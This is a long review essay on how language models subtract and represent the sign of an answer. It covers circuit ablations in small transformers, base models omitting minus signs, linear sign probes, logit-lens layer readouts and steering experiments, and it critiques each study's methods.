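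Zhao and colleagues then tested the models on pairs that differed in a single digit. The models soon learned to compare numbers that differed only in the thousands, such as 7241 and 3241. About 200 steps into training, as the models were learning to write "=", their errors on these pairs rose again, and later fell. The researchers suggest that the three matching digits made the models more likely to write "=". In the digit-comparison algorithm, the leftmost differing digit decides the answer, so matching digits after it have no effect. At that stage, the models seem to have been adding up evidence from all the columns instead.

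### Removing everything outside the circuit

Quirke and colleagues built their maps largely by ablation. They replaced one node's output at a time with its average over many questions and checked which answers got worse. This can show that a node is necessary, but not that the mapped nodes are enough to do the task, so they also tested the model with every node outside the map disrupted.

The map was sufficient for addition. In subtraction, the mixed models always got the sign right, including for negative answers, but got some digits wrong. The map contained enough information to compare the whole numbers but lacked something needed for the individual columns.

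The missing parts were attention heads in the last layer, at the positions where the model writes the affected digits. Restoring about ten of these nodes brought subtraction accuracy back to at least 94%. Restoring randomly chosen nodes instead barely changed accuracy until there were about 80 of them.

These heads attend to the lower digits of the operands and supply the borrow information. From their combined output, the team could decode with 100% accuracy whether the column needed a borrow. Patching the whole group changed the digit the model wrote every time, while matched control patches never did. Patching any one head had almost no effect because the others could supply the same information, which is also why ablating one node at a time had missed them. In the eight-digit mixed model, a single head supplies the borrow information, so the method doesn't require this redundancy.

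The same redundancy could hide a comparison in larger models, where researchers often patch one head at a time.

### A shared direction for borrows

In one mixed model, the hidden-state directions that encode the settled borrow for positive and negative answers were nearly parallel, with an absolute cosine of about 0.9 (1 would mean the same line). The direction for carries in addition was nearly perpendicular to both, at about 0.21. The model therefore seems to encode borrows separately from carries, and in much the same way for both signs.

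The meaning of that code is less clear. In b − a, a column loses 1 when b's lower digits are smaller than a's, the opposite of the condition in a − b. If the direction is the same for both signs, it probably means "take 1 from this column". If it reverses, it could mean "a's lower digits are smaller than b's", which would be a relational encoding. An absolute cosine can't distinguish these cases because it is the same whether or not the direction reverses.

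The model stores its borrows simply, but it chooses between addition and subtraction through activity spread over many dimensions. When the team patched all the activity that makes this choice into a subtraction question, the model gave the correct digit for addition 96% of the time. No single direction they tried produced the same switch.

### What the team could not locate

Quirke and colleagues can show where the final borrow arrives and how it affects the digit, but not where the model computes it. No single head seems to identify the column that determines the borrow. They also don't know how the model represents the sign in the residual stream, only that some heads attend to the sign token. Their evidence that the model compares the operands is therefore much stronger than their evidence about how it stores the result.

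The most thorough causal tests covered four models, only two of which subtract. The evidence that the other accurate models use the same algorithm comes from an automated search for the expected nodes and from ablation. The results on sufficiency and the restored nodes come from one training run per model.

The team does not claim that large language models subtract this way, and notes that researchers have found different, hybrid circuits for addition in those models. Tokenisation is one reason to expect the methods to differ. In the small models, an attention head can attend directly to the two digits in a column. Llama 3 reads 325 as a single token, so it would first have to extract the digits from that token's vector. Levy and Geva's digit circles suggest that it could extract them, but nobody has shown that Llama compares digits column by column to find the sign of the answer.

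## Why models leave out the minus sign

The small transformers in the previous section had to write a sign before every subtraction answer, and the best of them almost never got it wrong. Large models trained on ordinary text often get the sign wrong. Jobanputra and colleagues tested eight base models from four families on subtractions of the form a − b, with equal numbers of problems where a was larger and where b was larger. Every operand was a single token for the model being tested. The Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models could therefore be tested on numbers from 0 to 999, from which the team sampled 2,000 pairs. The Qwen3 and Gemma 2 models were limited to single digits, which give only 45 pairs of each kind.

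Each pair appeared in five prompt formats, from a bare equation to a one-sentence instruction. All five ended with the opening brace of a LaTeX answer box, so the base models had to begin the answer immediately. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on problems with a negative result, both when the sign must be correct and when it is ignored. The last column gives the percentage for each model's instruction-tuned version, with no examples in the prompt and the correct sign required.

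| Model | No examples | No examples, sign ignored | Five examples | Five examples, sign ignored | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.3 | 24.9 | 0.0 | 95.6 | 100.0 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 2.7 | 33.8 | 0.0 | 92.0 | 100.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1 | 33.5 | 31.5 | 87.7 | 91.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.2 | 49.1 | 1.5 | 90.7 | 99.9 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 3.7 | 95.6 | 19.0 | 99.1 | 99.5 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 13.7 | 96.6 | 5.1 | 94.5 | 88.3 |
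| Qwen3-8B | 4.4 | 36.9 | 4.9 | 96.4 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 64.4 | 72.4 | 55.1 | 90.7 | 100.0 |

Nearly all the base models did well when the result was positive, but their failure on negative results lowered their overall scores by almost half. OLMo-2-32B, for example, got more than 99% of additions right but only about 56% of subtractions. Qwen3-14B was the only base model that wrote most negative answers correctly. Accuracy was generally lower with longer numbers, of up to three tokens each, but the gap between positive and negative results remained.

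The team then rewrote a − b as −b + a, so that 3 − 7 became −7 + 3, and found the same pattern. They conclude that the models have trouble writing a negative number, whatever the operation. However, the answer to the rewritten problems still had to go inside the box, so the format could also be the cause.

The wording might also have contributed. Three of the five formats ask for the "difference", and in everyday English the difference between 3 and 7 is 4. But Llama-3.1-70B averaged only 0.2% accuracy across the five formats, so it was right at most about 1% of the time in any one of them, including the two whose instructions don't use the word.

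### How often the magnitude is right

Jobanputra and colleagues describe the typical error as the correct magnitude without its minus sign. This description fits the OLMo 2 models even when the prompt contains no examples. Ignoring the sign when scoring answers raises OLMo-2-13B's accuracy from 3.7% to 95.6%.

A missing minus sign doesn't describe Gemma-2-9B's errors well, since its accuracy rises only from 1.3% to 24.9% when the sign is ignored. Nine of the 45 digit pairs differ by exactly 1, so a model that always wrote 1 would score 20%. Qwen3-8B's results are more puzzling. It was almost perfect on problems such as 7 − 3, but when the smaller digit came first, it got the magnitude right only 36.9% of the time. The paper doesn't list the answers with the wrong magnitude, which could help explain the errors. If the model wrote 6 for 3 − 7, for instance, it would be making the borrowing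 mistake that turns 325 − 329 into 996.

Adding solved examples to the prompt corrected most of the errors in magnitude. With five examples, every model got the magnitude right at least 87% of the time. With ten, Gemma-2-9B wrote the right digit in 224 of 225 problems but never gave a correct negative answer. Omitting the sign is therefore a very regular error, but many of the failures without examples were errors of other kinds.

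A correct magnitude is some evidence that the model has compared the operands, because column-by-column subtraction needs their order to get the digits right. OLMo-2-13B, which was tested on operands up to 999, may well have used their order to find the magnitude and then left out the minus sign.

The model could also have used a method that ignores the order of the numbers. A neuron that responds whenever two numbers are about four apart, in either direction, would make 4 a more likely answer to both 325 − 329 and 329 − 325. Nikankin and colleagues found many neurons tuned to particular results, but their subtraction problems had no negative answers. Zhu and colleagues also probed subtraction and got results much like those for addition, but they too kept only problems whose first number was larger.

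### What the sign probe can show

To test whether the models encoded the sign internally, Jobanputra and colleagues trained linear probes on the final layer of Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B to predict whether the result was positive or negative. Averaged over five runs, the probes were right 100% of the time for Gemma and Qwen and 99.7% for Llama. The three models themselves answered at most 8% of the problems with negative results correctly, so most of the negative results that the probes identified must have come from problems the models got wrong.

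The perfect score for Gemma and Qwen is weak evidence that they encode which number is larger. The single-token data contain 90 pairs of digits, or 450 prompts, and the hidden states have thousands of dimensions. A linear classifier of that size can usually fit any labels on 450 points, even random ones, so only its accuracy on new pairs is informative. Predicting new pairs is also easy, because the probe only has to learn a score for each of the ten digits and check whether a's score is higher than b's. It could do this even if the hidden state recorded only which two digits were in the prompt and nothing about their size.

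The paper doesn't describe how the team split the prompts into training and test sets. The Llama accuracies are all multiples of 0.04 percentage points, which would fit a test set of 2,500 prompts, a quarter of the 10,000 available. If the team chose that quarter at random, over 99% of the test prompts would have had the same two numbers as a training prompt in a different format. The probe could then have done well partly by memorizing pairs. Keeping all prompts with the same two numbers in the same set would rule this out.

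Llama is still the stronger case, because its numbers run from 0 to 999 and the sample contains only a tiny fraction of the possible pairs. But most random pairs are far apart, so a probe that guessed on pairs within 3 of each other and got all the others right would score 99.7%, the same as the real probe. Accuracy on close pairs alone would show how small a difference the probe can detect.

The appendix on longer numbers partly makes up for the small digit sets. With multi-token operands, the probes scored 99.6% for Gemma, 99.1% for Llama and 99.9% for Qwen. In Gemma and Qwen, these operands have more than one digit, so a probe can no longer succeed by learning one score for each of the ten digits. The sign is almost certainly decodable in all three models. But as the first section showed, a linear probe can also get the sign by subtracting one stored value from the other.

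A simple control would be to train the same probe on addition prompts, such as "325 + 329 =", where the model has no reason to work out which number is larger. If the probe reached 99% there too, its accuracy on subtraction would be very weak evidence of how the model subtracts.

Probing every layer would also help. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) did this for three-digit addition in the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B, in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*. The model got half of their 800 sums wrong, yet simple probes in the last few layers identified the first digit of the correct answer more than 90% of the time. At layer 5, probes read the digits of both operands with 88 to 100% accuracy, but they could not predict the sum well until much later layers. If the probes were doing the addition themselves, they should have succeeded as soon as they could read the operands. Sun and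 colleagues conclude that the later layers probably hold partial, noisy information about the right answer, which the probe cleans up.

Jobanputra and colleagues probed only the final layer, so it is unknown at which layer the sign becomes readable. If it became readable only in a late layer, that would suggest that the model had computed something, but an early appearance would be ambiguous because a linear probe can find the sign as soon as both operands are in the same hidden state. The team also did not intervene on the models, so their results don't show that the models use this information.

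### Three explanations for the missing sign

Jobanputra and colleagues think the models encode the sign but fail to include it in their output. Yuchi and colleagues found a similar gap between probe results and models' answers on comparison questions. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports a parallel outside arithmetic. When a model had picked the wrong one of about 50 candidate values, a linear probe on the final layer still recovered the right value 73.9% of the time, against about 2% by chance.

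If this explanation is correct, a base model lacks only a link between its record of the sign and the minus token. Solved examples might activate such a link, and instruction tuning could create one with little training. The tuned model should then get the sign right even for number sizes absent from its tuning data. Pushing the hidden state along the probe's direction should change the base model's answers very little and the tuned model's a lot.

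However, it is odd for a model to leave out the sign when its final layer encodes it, because only a normalisation step and one matrix multiplication separate that layer from the logits. There is no later component that could fail to use the sign, so the direction the probe found must contribute too little to the minus token's score.

Another explanation is that the model never compares the two numbers, and the probe works out the sign from their stored values. If so, solved examples could show the model what an answer should look like, but could not easily teach it to compare the numbers. Instruction tuning would have to teach the comparison or get the model to write out its working. OLMo-2-13B is hard to explain this way, unless it finds magnitudes by a method that ignores the order of the numbers.

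Alternatively, the comparison may affect the output, but too weakly to produce a minus sign. Most numbers in ordinary text have no minus sign, so a model may strongly favor starting an answer with a digit. The minus token's logit could rise by several points whenever a is smaller than b and still stay below that of the highest-scoring digit. A probe would detect the rise perfectly, because its threshold is fitted separately. If this explanation is right, solved examples with negative answers should help and examples with positive answers should hurt. Instruction tuning would only need to weaken the preference for starting with a digit.

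*How does a toy 2 digit subtraction transformer predict the sign of the output?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a one-layer model with a preference of this kind. The model writes a plus or minus sign before each two-digit answer. Without information about the operands, it assigns a logit of 18.6 to plus and 6.2 to minus, although plus is correct for only 50.5% of all possible problems.

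Over half of its 512 neurons receive an input that varies with a − b. When b is larger, these neurons raise the score of minus and lower that of plus in proportion to the gap. When the author replaced every neuron's input with a straight-line function of a − b, the sign was right 97.9% of the time, down from 98.5%. The model therefore chooses plus by default, without detecting that the answer is positive, and switches to minus only when the signal for a negative answer is strong enough, so its errors should be concentrated where b is only slightly larger than a.

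That model had seen positive and negative answers about equally often, so its bias did little harm. Training on web text is more likely to bias a model toward a digit. Agarwal and colleagues suggest a related asymmetry, that people write a minus sign before negative results (−67) but almost never a plus sign before positive ones (+67). They have not measured how often each form occurs in training text.

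In the base version of Qwen2.5-72B, however, they found a component late in the network that favours minus over plus even when the model writes plus. This is compatible with a preference for digits, because they compared only the two signs. A model could tend to omit the sign but still favour minus over plus when it has to write one.

The logits would show directly whether information about the sign raises the minus token's score, but not enough to beat a digit. If so, the minus token should score clearly higher on 325 − 329 than on 329 − 325, even when the model writes a digit both times. Adding a fixed amount to the minus token's score on every problem should then correct most negative answers without making the positive ones wrong. Jobanputra and colleagues report the written answers and the probe results, but not these scores.

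### Why solved examples help so unevenly

None of the three explanations predicts how solved examples affected the signs. With ten examples instead of none, accuracy with the sign counted fell in five of the eight base models. In Qwen3-14B it fell from 64.4% to 15.1%, while accuracy on the magnitude alone rose from 72.4% to 88.9%. The share of its correct-magnitude answers that also had the right sign therefore dropped from 89% to 17%. In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy with the sign counted rose from 8.1% with no examples to 31.5% with five and 29.3% with ten. The paper concludes that examples reduce errors in most base models, but this holds only for the magnitudes.

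The signs of the answers in the examples could matter a great deal, but the paper doesn't report them. Mostly positive answers would strengthen a preference for digits over the minus sign. If about half the answers were negative, it would be hard to explain why the Gemma models stopped writing correct negative answers altogether.

An older base model, GPT-3, learned much more from examples. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced the model, tested it on questions such as "What is 34 minus 53?", with operands drawn at random from 0 to 99 or from 0 to 999. With solved examples in the prompt, the 175-billion-parameter version answered 98.9% of the two-digit problems and 94.2% of the three-digit ones correctly. Nearly half of such problems have a negative answer, so a model that always left out the minus sign could score only about 50%. Even if all of GPT-3's errors were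 on problems with negative answers, it got about 98% of those right for two-digit numbers and 88% for three-digit ones.

*A Survey on GPT-3* (2022) reports that GPT-3 scored 58.0% and 48.3% on subtraction without examples. Those scores would fit a model that usually omits the minus sign, but they don't separate positive from negative answers, and GPT-3 also did badly on addition without examples. The results do show that a base model can learn from its prompt to write negative answers reliably, so pretraining alone doesn't explain why the newer models fail to do so.

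The answer box may be part of the reason. GPT-3's prompts marked the start of the answer with "A:", whereas the 2025 prompts ended in an opening brace. Tokenizers often merge common pairs of punctuation marks into one token. If a tokenizer has a single token for a brace followed by a minus sign, negative answers in boxes will usually start with that token in the training data, and a separate brace will rarely be followed by a minus sign. A prompt that ends in a separate brace would then lead the model to predict a positive answer.

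Solved examples would make this worse, because each negative example would contain the merged token and each positive one the separate brace. The model would learn to give the right magnitude without a sign, as Gemma-2-9B did in 224 of 225 problems. This is a conjecture, since the paper doesn't discuss how the tokenizers split the box. It also can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B did write many minus signs after the brace. It would be easy to test by ending the prompt at the equals sign.

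### Instruction-tuned and newer models

The instruction-tuned versions got between 88.3% and 100% of the negative answers right without any examples. Jobanputra and colleagues attribute this to the tuning data. They could check only the data for OLMo 2, which are public, and found school and competition mathematics problems with negative results. This makes their explanation plausible, but they did not test whether removing those problems would bring the error back.

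The base and tuned models also differed in how they were tested, not only in their training. The base models could write up to 20 tokens, always chose the most probable one, and had to continue from inside the box. The tuned models could write up to 500 tokens, used their developers' recommended sampling settings, and answered in a chat format, where they would normally open the box themselves. They could therefore work through the problem before answering, and could write a brace and a minus sign as one token.

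All three explanations predict that instruction tuning improves the results, so the tuned models' high scores don't help us choose between them. A fairer comparison would make the tuned models continue from inside the box, as the base models did. If they still wrote the minus sign, the training would be responsible for the improvement. If they left it out, much of the base models' apparent failure would come from the way the team prompted them.

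No other published study appears to have repeated the base-model test or the sign probe. The closest check on other tuned models is a control experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, who gave five such models 48 subtractions each, such as 476 − 675, of which 25 had negative answers. The models wrote the correct sign in 237 of 240 solutions, and all three errors came from Gemma-3-27B. At the last layer, the sign the model wrote always had a logit at least 6 higher than the other sign's. But the prompt asked the models to show all their steps and to write a plus or minus sign with the answer, so they did not have to answer immediately or choose whether to write a sign.

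Tests of the leading commercial models have covered other errors. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) analysed errors in adding long integers. Misaligned digits and failed carries accounted for 87.9% of the errors by Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% of those by GPT-5 and 92.4% of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The paper did not report a similar breakdown for subtraction.

In *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, Ni (2026) calls the missing minus "sign blindness" and classifies it as a failure to carry out a procedure, not a failure to represent numbers. That would fit a model that represents the sign but doesn't write it. But Ni counts comparing two numbers as representation, so a model that leaves out the sign because it never compared the operands would have a representation failure. Ni tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 on a wide range of number tasks, but doesn't report results for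 negative answers separately. Jobanputra and colleagues could not include commercial models because the developers don't offer access to the base versions.

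## Which layers write the sign, and whether changing them corrects errors

The sign probes in the previous section read only the final layer and left the models' computation unchanged. Agarwal and colleagues measured the preference for plus or minus at every layer of five open instruction-tuned models with 14 to 72 billion parameters. They then altered the layers that contributed most to that preference. They studied longer calculations in which a model writes one wrong sign and does the rest of the arithmetic correctly.

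One of their two tasks was to compute the determinant of a 4×4 matrix, a single number that depends on all 16 entries. The usual method multiplies each entry in the top row by the determinant of a smaller matrix, called a minor, and combines the products with alternating signs:

det(A) = a₁₁M₁₁ − a₁₂M₁₂ + a₁₃M₁₃ − a₁₄M₁₄

In one solution, Qwen-2.5-72B put a minus sign before the third term and answered 323 instead of 83, although every product had the right magnitude. The other task was integration by parts, where each use of the rule ∫u dv = uv − ∫v du adds a minus sign.

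The determinant problems follow the same team's earlier benchmark, *LinAlg-Bench* (Agarwal, Rajbhar and Tariq J., 2026), which gave ten models 660 linear algebra problems and classified the 1,156 wrong answers by the first mistake in each. The first mistake was a sign error (right magnitude, wrong sign) in 33% of failures on 3×3 matrices and 31% on 4×4 matrices. The share fell to 17% on 5×5 matrices, where models more often stopped calculating and made up an answer. The benchmark produced too few sign errors for interventions, so the team generated between 675 and 4,050 new determinant problems per model.

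### Reading the sign at each layer

The study covers 3,253 solutions, 1,528 with a sign error and 1,725 without. Of the errors, 1,037 were wrong minus signs and 491 were wrong plus signs. The researchers used 1,000 of the solutions to choose layers and settings, and held out the rest for testing.

They fed each model its own solution up to the token just before the sign. At every layer, they then converted the hidden state into token scores as if that layer were the last, a technique called the logit lens, and calculated

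lead = logit of the sign the model wrote − logit of the other sign

The lead peaked in the last quarter of the layers in 70 to 100% of errors, depending on the model and task. When the sign was correct, the lead peaked just as late, except for Gemma-3-27B on determinants, where it peaked in the last quarter in only 36% of cases.

These percentages leave out cases where the written sign led by less than 2 logits at the final layer, which removes about a third of the determinant errors. In some of those, the other sign was ahead, even though the models had always written their most probable token. In Mistral-Small-24B, the written sign was ahead in only 80 of the 132 held-out determinant errors that the team later steered. The replay may not have reproduced the original run exactly, or the model may have written the sign as part of a different token.

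The late peak shows when a preference for one sign token becomes visible to the logit lens, but the model could have determined which sign to write well before then. The logit lens detects only information that is already in the form of output scores. At the answer's position, it would probably miss a comparison like the one that Hindupur and colleagues traced to the middle layers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

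### Layers that favour minus and layers that strengthen either sign

Of all the layers' MLPs, those in a few late layers added most to the lead in every model except Phi-4, where the contributions were more spread out. The table gives the average contribution of one such layer per model on determinant errors, in logits, and its direction.

| Model and layer | When the model wrote minus | When the model wrote plus |
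|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B, layer 75 | 1.74 towards minus | 0.72 towards minus |
| Gemma-3-27B, layer 58 | 2.18 towards minus | 0.98 towards minus |
| Llama-3.3-70B, layer 79 | 1.13 towards minus | 2.99 towards plus |
| Phi-4, layer 39 | 0.97 towards minus | 1.56 towards plus |
| Mistral-Small-24B, layer 39 | 0.18 towards minus | no clear direction |

The Qwen and Gemma layers push the output towards minus whichever sign the model writes, and Agarwal and colleagues call such layers stamps. The Llama and Phi-4 layers are amplifiers, which strengthen whichever sign the model writes. These labels don't always apply in other cases. Gemma's layer 58 acted as an amplifier on correct determinants and throughout integration by parts. None of the main layers pushed the output towards plus regardless of the sign the model wrote.

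A fixed preference need not cause errors, because other parts of the model can outweigh it, as they did in the toy subtraction model that wrote plus by default.

In Qwen, part of the preference for minus comes from pretraining. The researchers replayed 49 short arithmetic texts through the base model. Layer 78 of the base model added 3.44 logits towards minus where the text had a minus, and 1.23 towards minus even where the text had a plus. In the instruction-tuned model, the same layer added 4.82 and 1.99. Layer 75, however, favoured plus in the base model when the text had a plus, so tuning may have given it its fixed preference. The researchers did not compare base and tuned versions of the other four models.

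Ablation gave some causal support. Removing a single layer's contribution to the lead had little effect except in Llama. Removing the contributions of five layers together cut the lead on held-out determinant errors by 4.25 logits in Llama and 2.52 in Qwen, more than removing any of 40 random sets of five layers did. The team also removed individual attention heads in late layers, and no single removal cut the lead by more than 0.46 logits on held-out errors. They didn't test earlier heads, which could still supply the information that determines the sign.

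### Steering the sign

For the main intervention, the researchers edited the MLP outputs of two late layers in each model. They took the vector the model uses to score the minus token, subtracted the one for the plus token, and scaled the result to length 1. With d for this direction and h for the layer's output:

edited h = h − α (h · d) d

At α = 1, this removes what the layer adds along d. At α = 3, the main setting, it replaces that contribution with one twice as large in the opposite direction. The table shows how many signs in the held-out solutions changed at α = 3.

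| Model | Task | Wrong minus became plus | Correct minus became plus | Correct plus became minus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | determinants | 42 of 121 | 74 of 76 | 0 of 54 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | integration | 13 of 14 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 46 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | determinants | 6 of 25 | 49 of 123 | 0 of 18 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | integration | 10 of 25 | 0 of 50 | no cases |
| Gemma-3-27B | determinants | 17 of 41 | 70 of 93 | 6 of 45 |
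| Gemma-3-27B | integration | 15 of 28 | 63 of 150 | no cases |
| Mistral-Small-24B | determinants | 39 of 114 | 53 of 90 | 26 of 32 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | integration | 39 of 56 | 71 of 91 | 62 of 65 |
| Phi-4 | determinants | 5 of 122 | 2 of 137 | 1 of 12 |
| Phi-4 | integration | 3 of 68 | 0 of 93 | 0 of 53 |

The edit changed 93% of Llama's wrong minus signs in integration by parts, between 24% and 70% per task in Qwen, Gemma and Mistral-Small, and about 4% in Phi-4. A random direction of the same size changed 1 of 923 wrong minus signs across both batches, but this is a weak control, as it was in the birth-year experiments. The team recorded its predictions before testing the held-out cases, and 23 of the 29 it scored were correct.

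The edit removes minus signs more than it corrects errors. In Llama's determinants, it changed about a third of the wrong minus signs and nearly all of the correct ones. It looks more selective in Qwen's integration results, where it changed 10 of 25 wrong minus signs and none of the 50 correct ones. However, the correct minus signs may have had a wider margin over the alternatives, which would make them harder to change.

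The team counts nine of Llama's 42 apparent repairs in determinants as harmful because the original minus was right. All 42 were supposed to have a wrong minus at that position, so the annotation must sometimes have marked the wrong sign. The researchers also scored only the sign. When they let models continue after a strong edit, many solutions ended without a usable answer, so it is unclear how often a changed sign leads to a correct result.

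When the team replaced the output of Llama's layer 79 with its average from correct solutions that had the same written sign, only 8 of 189 determinant errors changed. The layer's output seems to be much the same for a correct minus sign as for an incorrect one, which suggests the mistake arises elsewhere.

### Why Phi-4 resisted

In Phi-4, 97% of determinant errors and 100% of integration errors peaked late, the highest combined figures of the five models. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that finding where a model writes a sign does not mean one can change the sign there.

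Phi-4's resistance has a simple explanation in the team's own numbers. On held-out determinant errors, the two edited layers added an average of 1.67 and 1.16 logits to the wrong sign's lead. An edit with α = 3 should therefore lower the lead by about

3 × (1.67 + 1.16) ≈ 8.5 logits

The measured drop was 8.0, but the lead averaged 19.5. The edit had the intended effect but was far too weak, partly because about 15 layers contribute to the sign in this model. At α = 12, editing layer 37 alone changed 12 of 57 determinant errors.

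The calculation above could have predicted the failure, since the output scores show the lead and the researchers' layer readout gives each layer's contribution. This contradicts their claim that only an intervention can reveal how large the lead is and how many layers share in producing it. Llama has the clearest amplifier and the highest success rate, which doesn't fit their suggestion that this edit works better on stamps than on amplifiers.

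Their broader warning still applies to work on comparison, where researchers often locate a signal first and then steer it. Barez and colleagues describe this as standard practice and caution that a component with a strong causal effect may be only a small part of the mechanism. *Predictive Memory Localization* (2026) found that, in three base models, knowing where the information was stored did little to predict the outcome of steering, but the response to a weak edit predicted the response to stronger versions well.

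### How far this applies to subtraction

The signs in these tasks mostly don't depend on which of two numbers is larger. In a determinant they alternate by position, and in integration by parts they come from the formula. The sign of a 2×2 minor, ad − bc, does depend on which product is larger, but the study doesn't report errors of that kind separately.

The closest evidence comes from the control in the previous section, in which the five models nearly always gave the right sign on 48 plain subtractions. In four of the models, the lead always peaked in the last quarter of the layers, usually at the final layer. In Gemma, it peaked there in only 22 of the 48 solutions, and in 25 it peaked at layer 5 of 62. On determinants, Gemma's early layers seemed to copy minus signs from the text just before, and the same may have happened here.

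The models showed their steps first, so they may have already written down which number was larger and taken the sign from that text instead of comparing the numbers again. The team reports no steering experiments on these problems.

A push towards minus is compatible with the missing minus signs that Jobanputra and colleagues found in base models, because minus competes with plus between two terms of a determinant but with a digit at the start of a short answer. Suppose the logits after "325 − 329 =" were 12 for minus, 8 for plus and 15 for the digit 4. The model would write 4 even though minus scored higher than plus. A layer with a fixed preference for minus would also raise the minus token's score after "329 − 325 =", so it would not help the model distinguish negative answers from positive ones.

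The tokens may also differ. Agarwal and colleagues measured signs with a space in front, but a minus directly after an opening brace has none. A layer that favours one token might not favour the other. Repeating their readout on short subtractions, comparing the minus with a digit instead of a plus, would show whether the same layers help or hinder a negative answer.

### A direct test of operand order

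Such a test would start from prompts like "325 − 329 =" and "329 − 325 =", which contain the same numbers and have answers that differ only in sign. The matching additions would be a control, as they would for the sign probe.

*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Merin, 2026) developed a protocol of this kind for other computed values. It checks whether a hidden state contains more than copies of the inputs, whether the candidate value follows the operation, and whether replacing that value changes the output. The last check matters most. When Merin asked Qwen2.5-7B for the capital of a given city's country, a probe could read the unstated country almost perfectly at the last token, yet replacing the whole hidden state there did not change the answer.

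The protocol would need some adjustment for operand order. Merin's first check compares a probe on the hidden state with one that receives only the separate digits of the inputs. The second probe could score 100% on order, because a weighted sum of the digits gives a − b. Most of the evidence would therefore have to come from the operation control and the replacement.

For the replacement, a researcher could find a direction that encodes which operand is larger and copy only the component along it from "900 − 200 =" into "325 − 329 =". If that component encodes only which operand is larger, the model should write 4. If it also encodes the operands' values, the answer should move towards 700. The results of Hindupur and colleagues suggest making the edit in the middle layers, at the second operand. The researcher could then check whether the edit also changes the late layers' contributions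 to the minus token. Such a change would connect the comparison to the layers that write the sign.

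## Whether errors begin in how each number is represented

A model may answer "329 − 325 =" wrongly because it encodes one number poorly, even if it compares the operands correctly. If it encodes 329 as 339, it can subtract perfectly and still write 14. It may also compute the right result but encode it too imprecisely for the last layers to pick the right token. On this explanation, the relation between the operands plays no part in the error.

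### Errors that involve a misread number

Kadlčík and colleagues tested whether poorly encoded operands cause errors. Their sinusoidal probe reads a number from its input vector, or embedding. A model has only one embedding per number, so they fitted the probe 20 times, each time testing it on numbers left out of the fitting. They then gave the models addition and subtraction problems and counted how many wrong answers involved an operand that the probe had misread. All figures in the table are percentages.

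| Model | Wrong additions | Share with a misread operand | Wrong subtractions | Share with a misread operand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 22.21 | 39.12 | 28.08 | 9.06 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1.12 | 21.34 | 0.36 | 29.51 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.21 | 41.22 | 0.17 | 26.83 |
| Llama 3 1B | 2.58 | 4.61 | 1.42 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3 3B | 0.45 | 1.24 | 0.15 | 1.04 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.24 | 8.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

Without a base rate, the proportion of all problems that contain a misread number, the shares of errors that contain one are weak evidence for the claim in the paper's abstract that the precision of the embeddings explains a large portion of the errors. If the probe misreads a fraction p of the operands, the base rate for random pairs is 1 − (1 − p)². A probe that misread 23% of the operands would therefore produce the 41% for OLMo 2 13B even if misreading were unrelated to errors. The shares also tend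 to be higher in models that the probe fits badly, where the base rate is higher too.

The paper lists the four numbers that the probe misread for Llama 3 1B (0, 4, 977 and 999), so their base rate in the addition problems can be calculated. Addition operands ran from 1 to 499, so 4 is the only one of these numbers that could appear. It is an operand in 0.4% of pairs but 4.6% of errors. If the team tested every pair, the model got about 30% of additions with 4 as an operand wrong, compared with 2.5% of the others.

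Subtraction operands ran up to 999, so they could include 4, 977 and 999. These three numbers appear in 0.6% of pairs but only 0.39% of errors, or about 28 wrong answers. Even if all 28 involved a 4, the model would still have gotten less than 3% of subtractions with a 4 wrong. The embedding of 4 is the same in both operations, so a poor embedding alone can't explain the failures in addition. The 0% for Llama 3 8B is uninformative because that model made only about 50 subtraction errors.

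The team also adjusted the four embeddings in Llama 3 1B until the probe decoded them correctly. The error rate fell from 17.6% to 13.0% in additions with one of these numbers as an operand or answer, and from 8.5% to 7.7% in multiplications. This is causal evidence that the embeddings contribute to errors, but nearly three quarters of the addition errors remained, and the team did not test the adjustment on subtraction. An incorrectly decoded number may also reflect an error in the probe rather than the model, since OLMo 2 32B got only 0.05% of additions and 0.37% of subtractions wrong despite its poor probe results.

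The first operand was always the larger one in the subtractions, so none of these results bear on missing minus signs.

### Steering towards a cleaner result

Štefánik and colleagues trained probes at each layer to read the results of additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions. Their new probe, which learns the frequency, phase and amplitude of a set of sine waves, read sums from Llama 3 1B with close to 100% accuracy and products with about 80%. In Llama 3.2 3B, the probe was more accurate when the model's own answer was right. The team suggests that the precision of the sine-wave encoding may determine whether the model answers correctly.

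To test this, they steered three models, including an OLMo 2 and a Phi 4 model, on multiplications and divisions that the models had got wrong. For each integer y from 0 to 999, they optimised a vector e until the probe read it as y. They then mixed the vector for the right answer into the hidden state h:

steered h = αh + (1 − α)e

Setting α to 1 leaves the state unchanged, and setting it to 0 replaces the state with the vector. The team steered upper layers where the probe was at least 10% accurate, such as layers 22 to 24 for division in the OLMo model and layer 37 for multiplication in the Phi model. Depending on the layer, steering corrected up to 30% of multiplication errors and up to 42% of division errors.

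These are best-case results, since the team chose the most successful α for each layer and operation. They steered only wrong answers, so any damage to correct ones is unknown. A bigger problem is that the added vector contains the right answer. The corrections therefore show that later layers can use a number supplied in this code, but not that the original errors came from an imprecise code. A better test would steer the state towards a clean version of whatever number the probe already reads there. Steering towards a wrong number would also show how often the model writes the number it receives.

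An appendix reports how often a probe at any layer could find the right result, apparently for Llama 3.2 3B:

| | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answers that were right | 100% | 99.8% | 90.4% | 5.9% |
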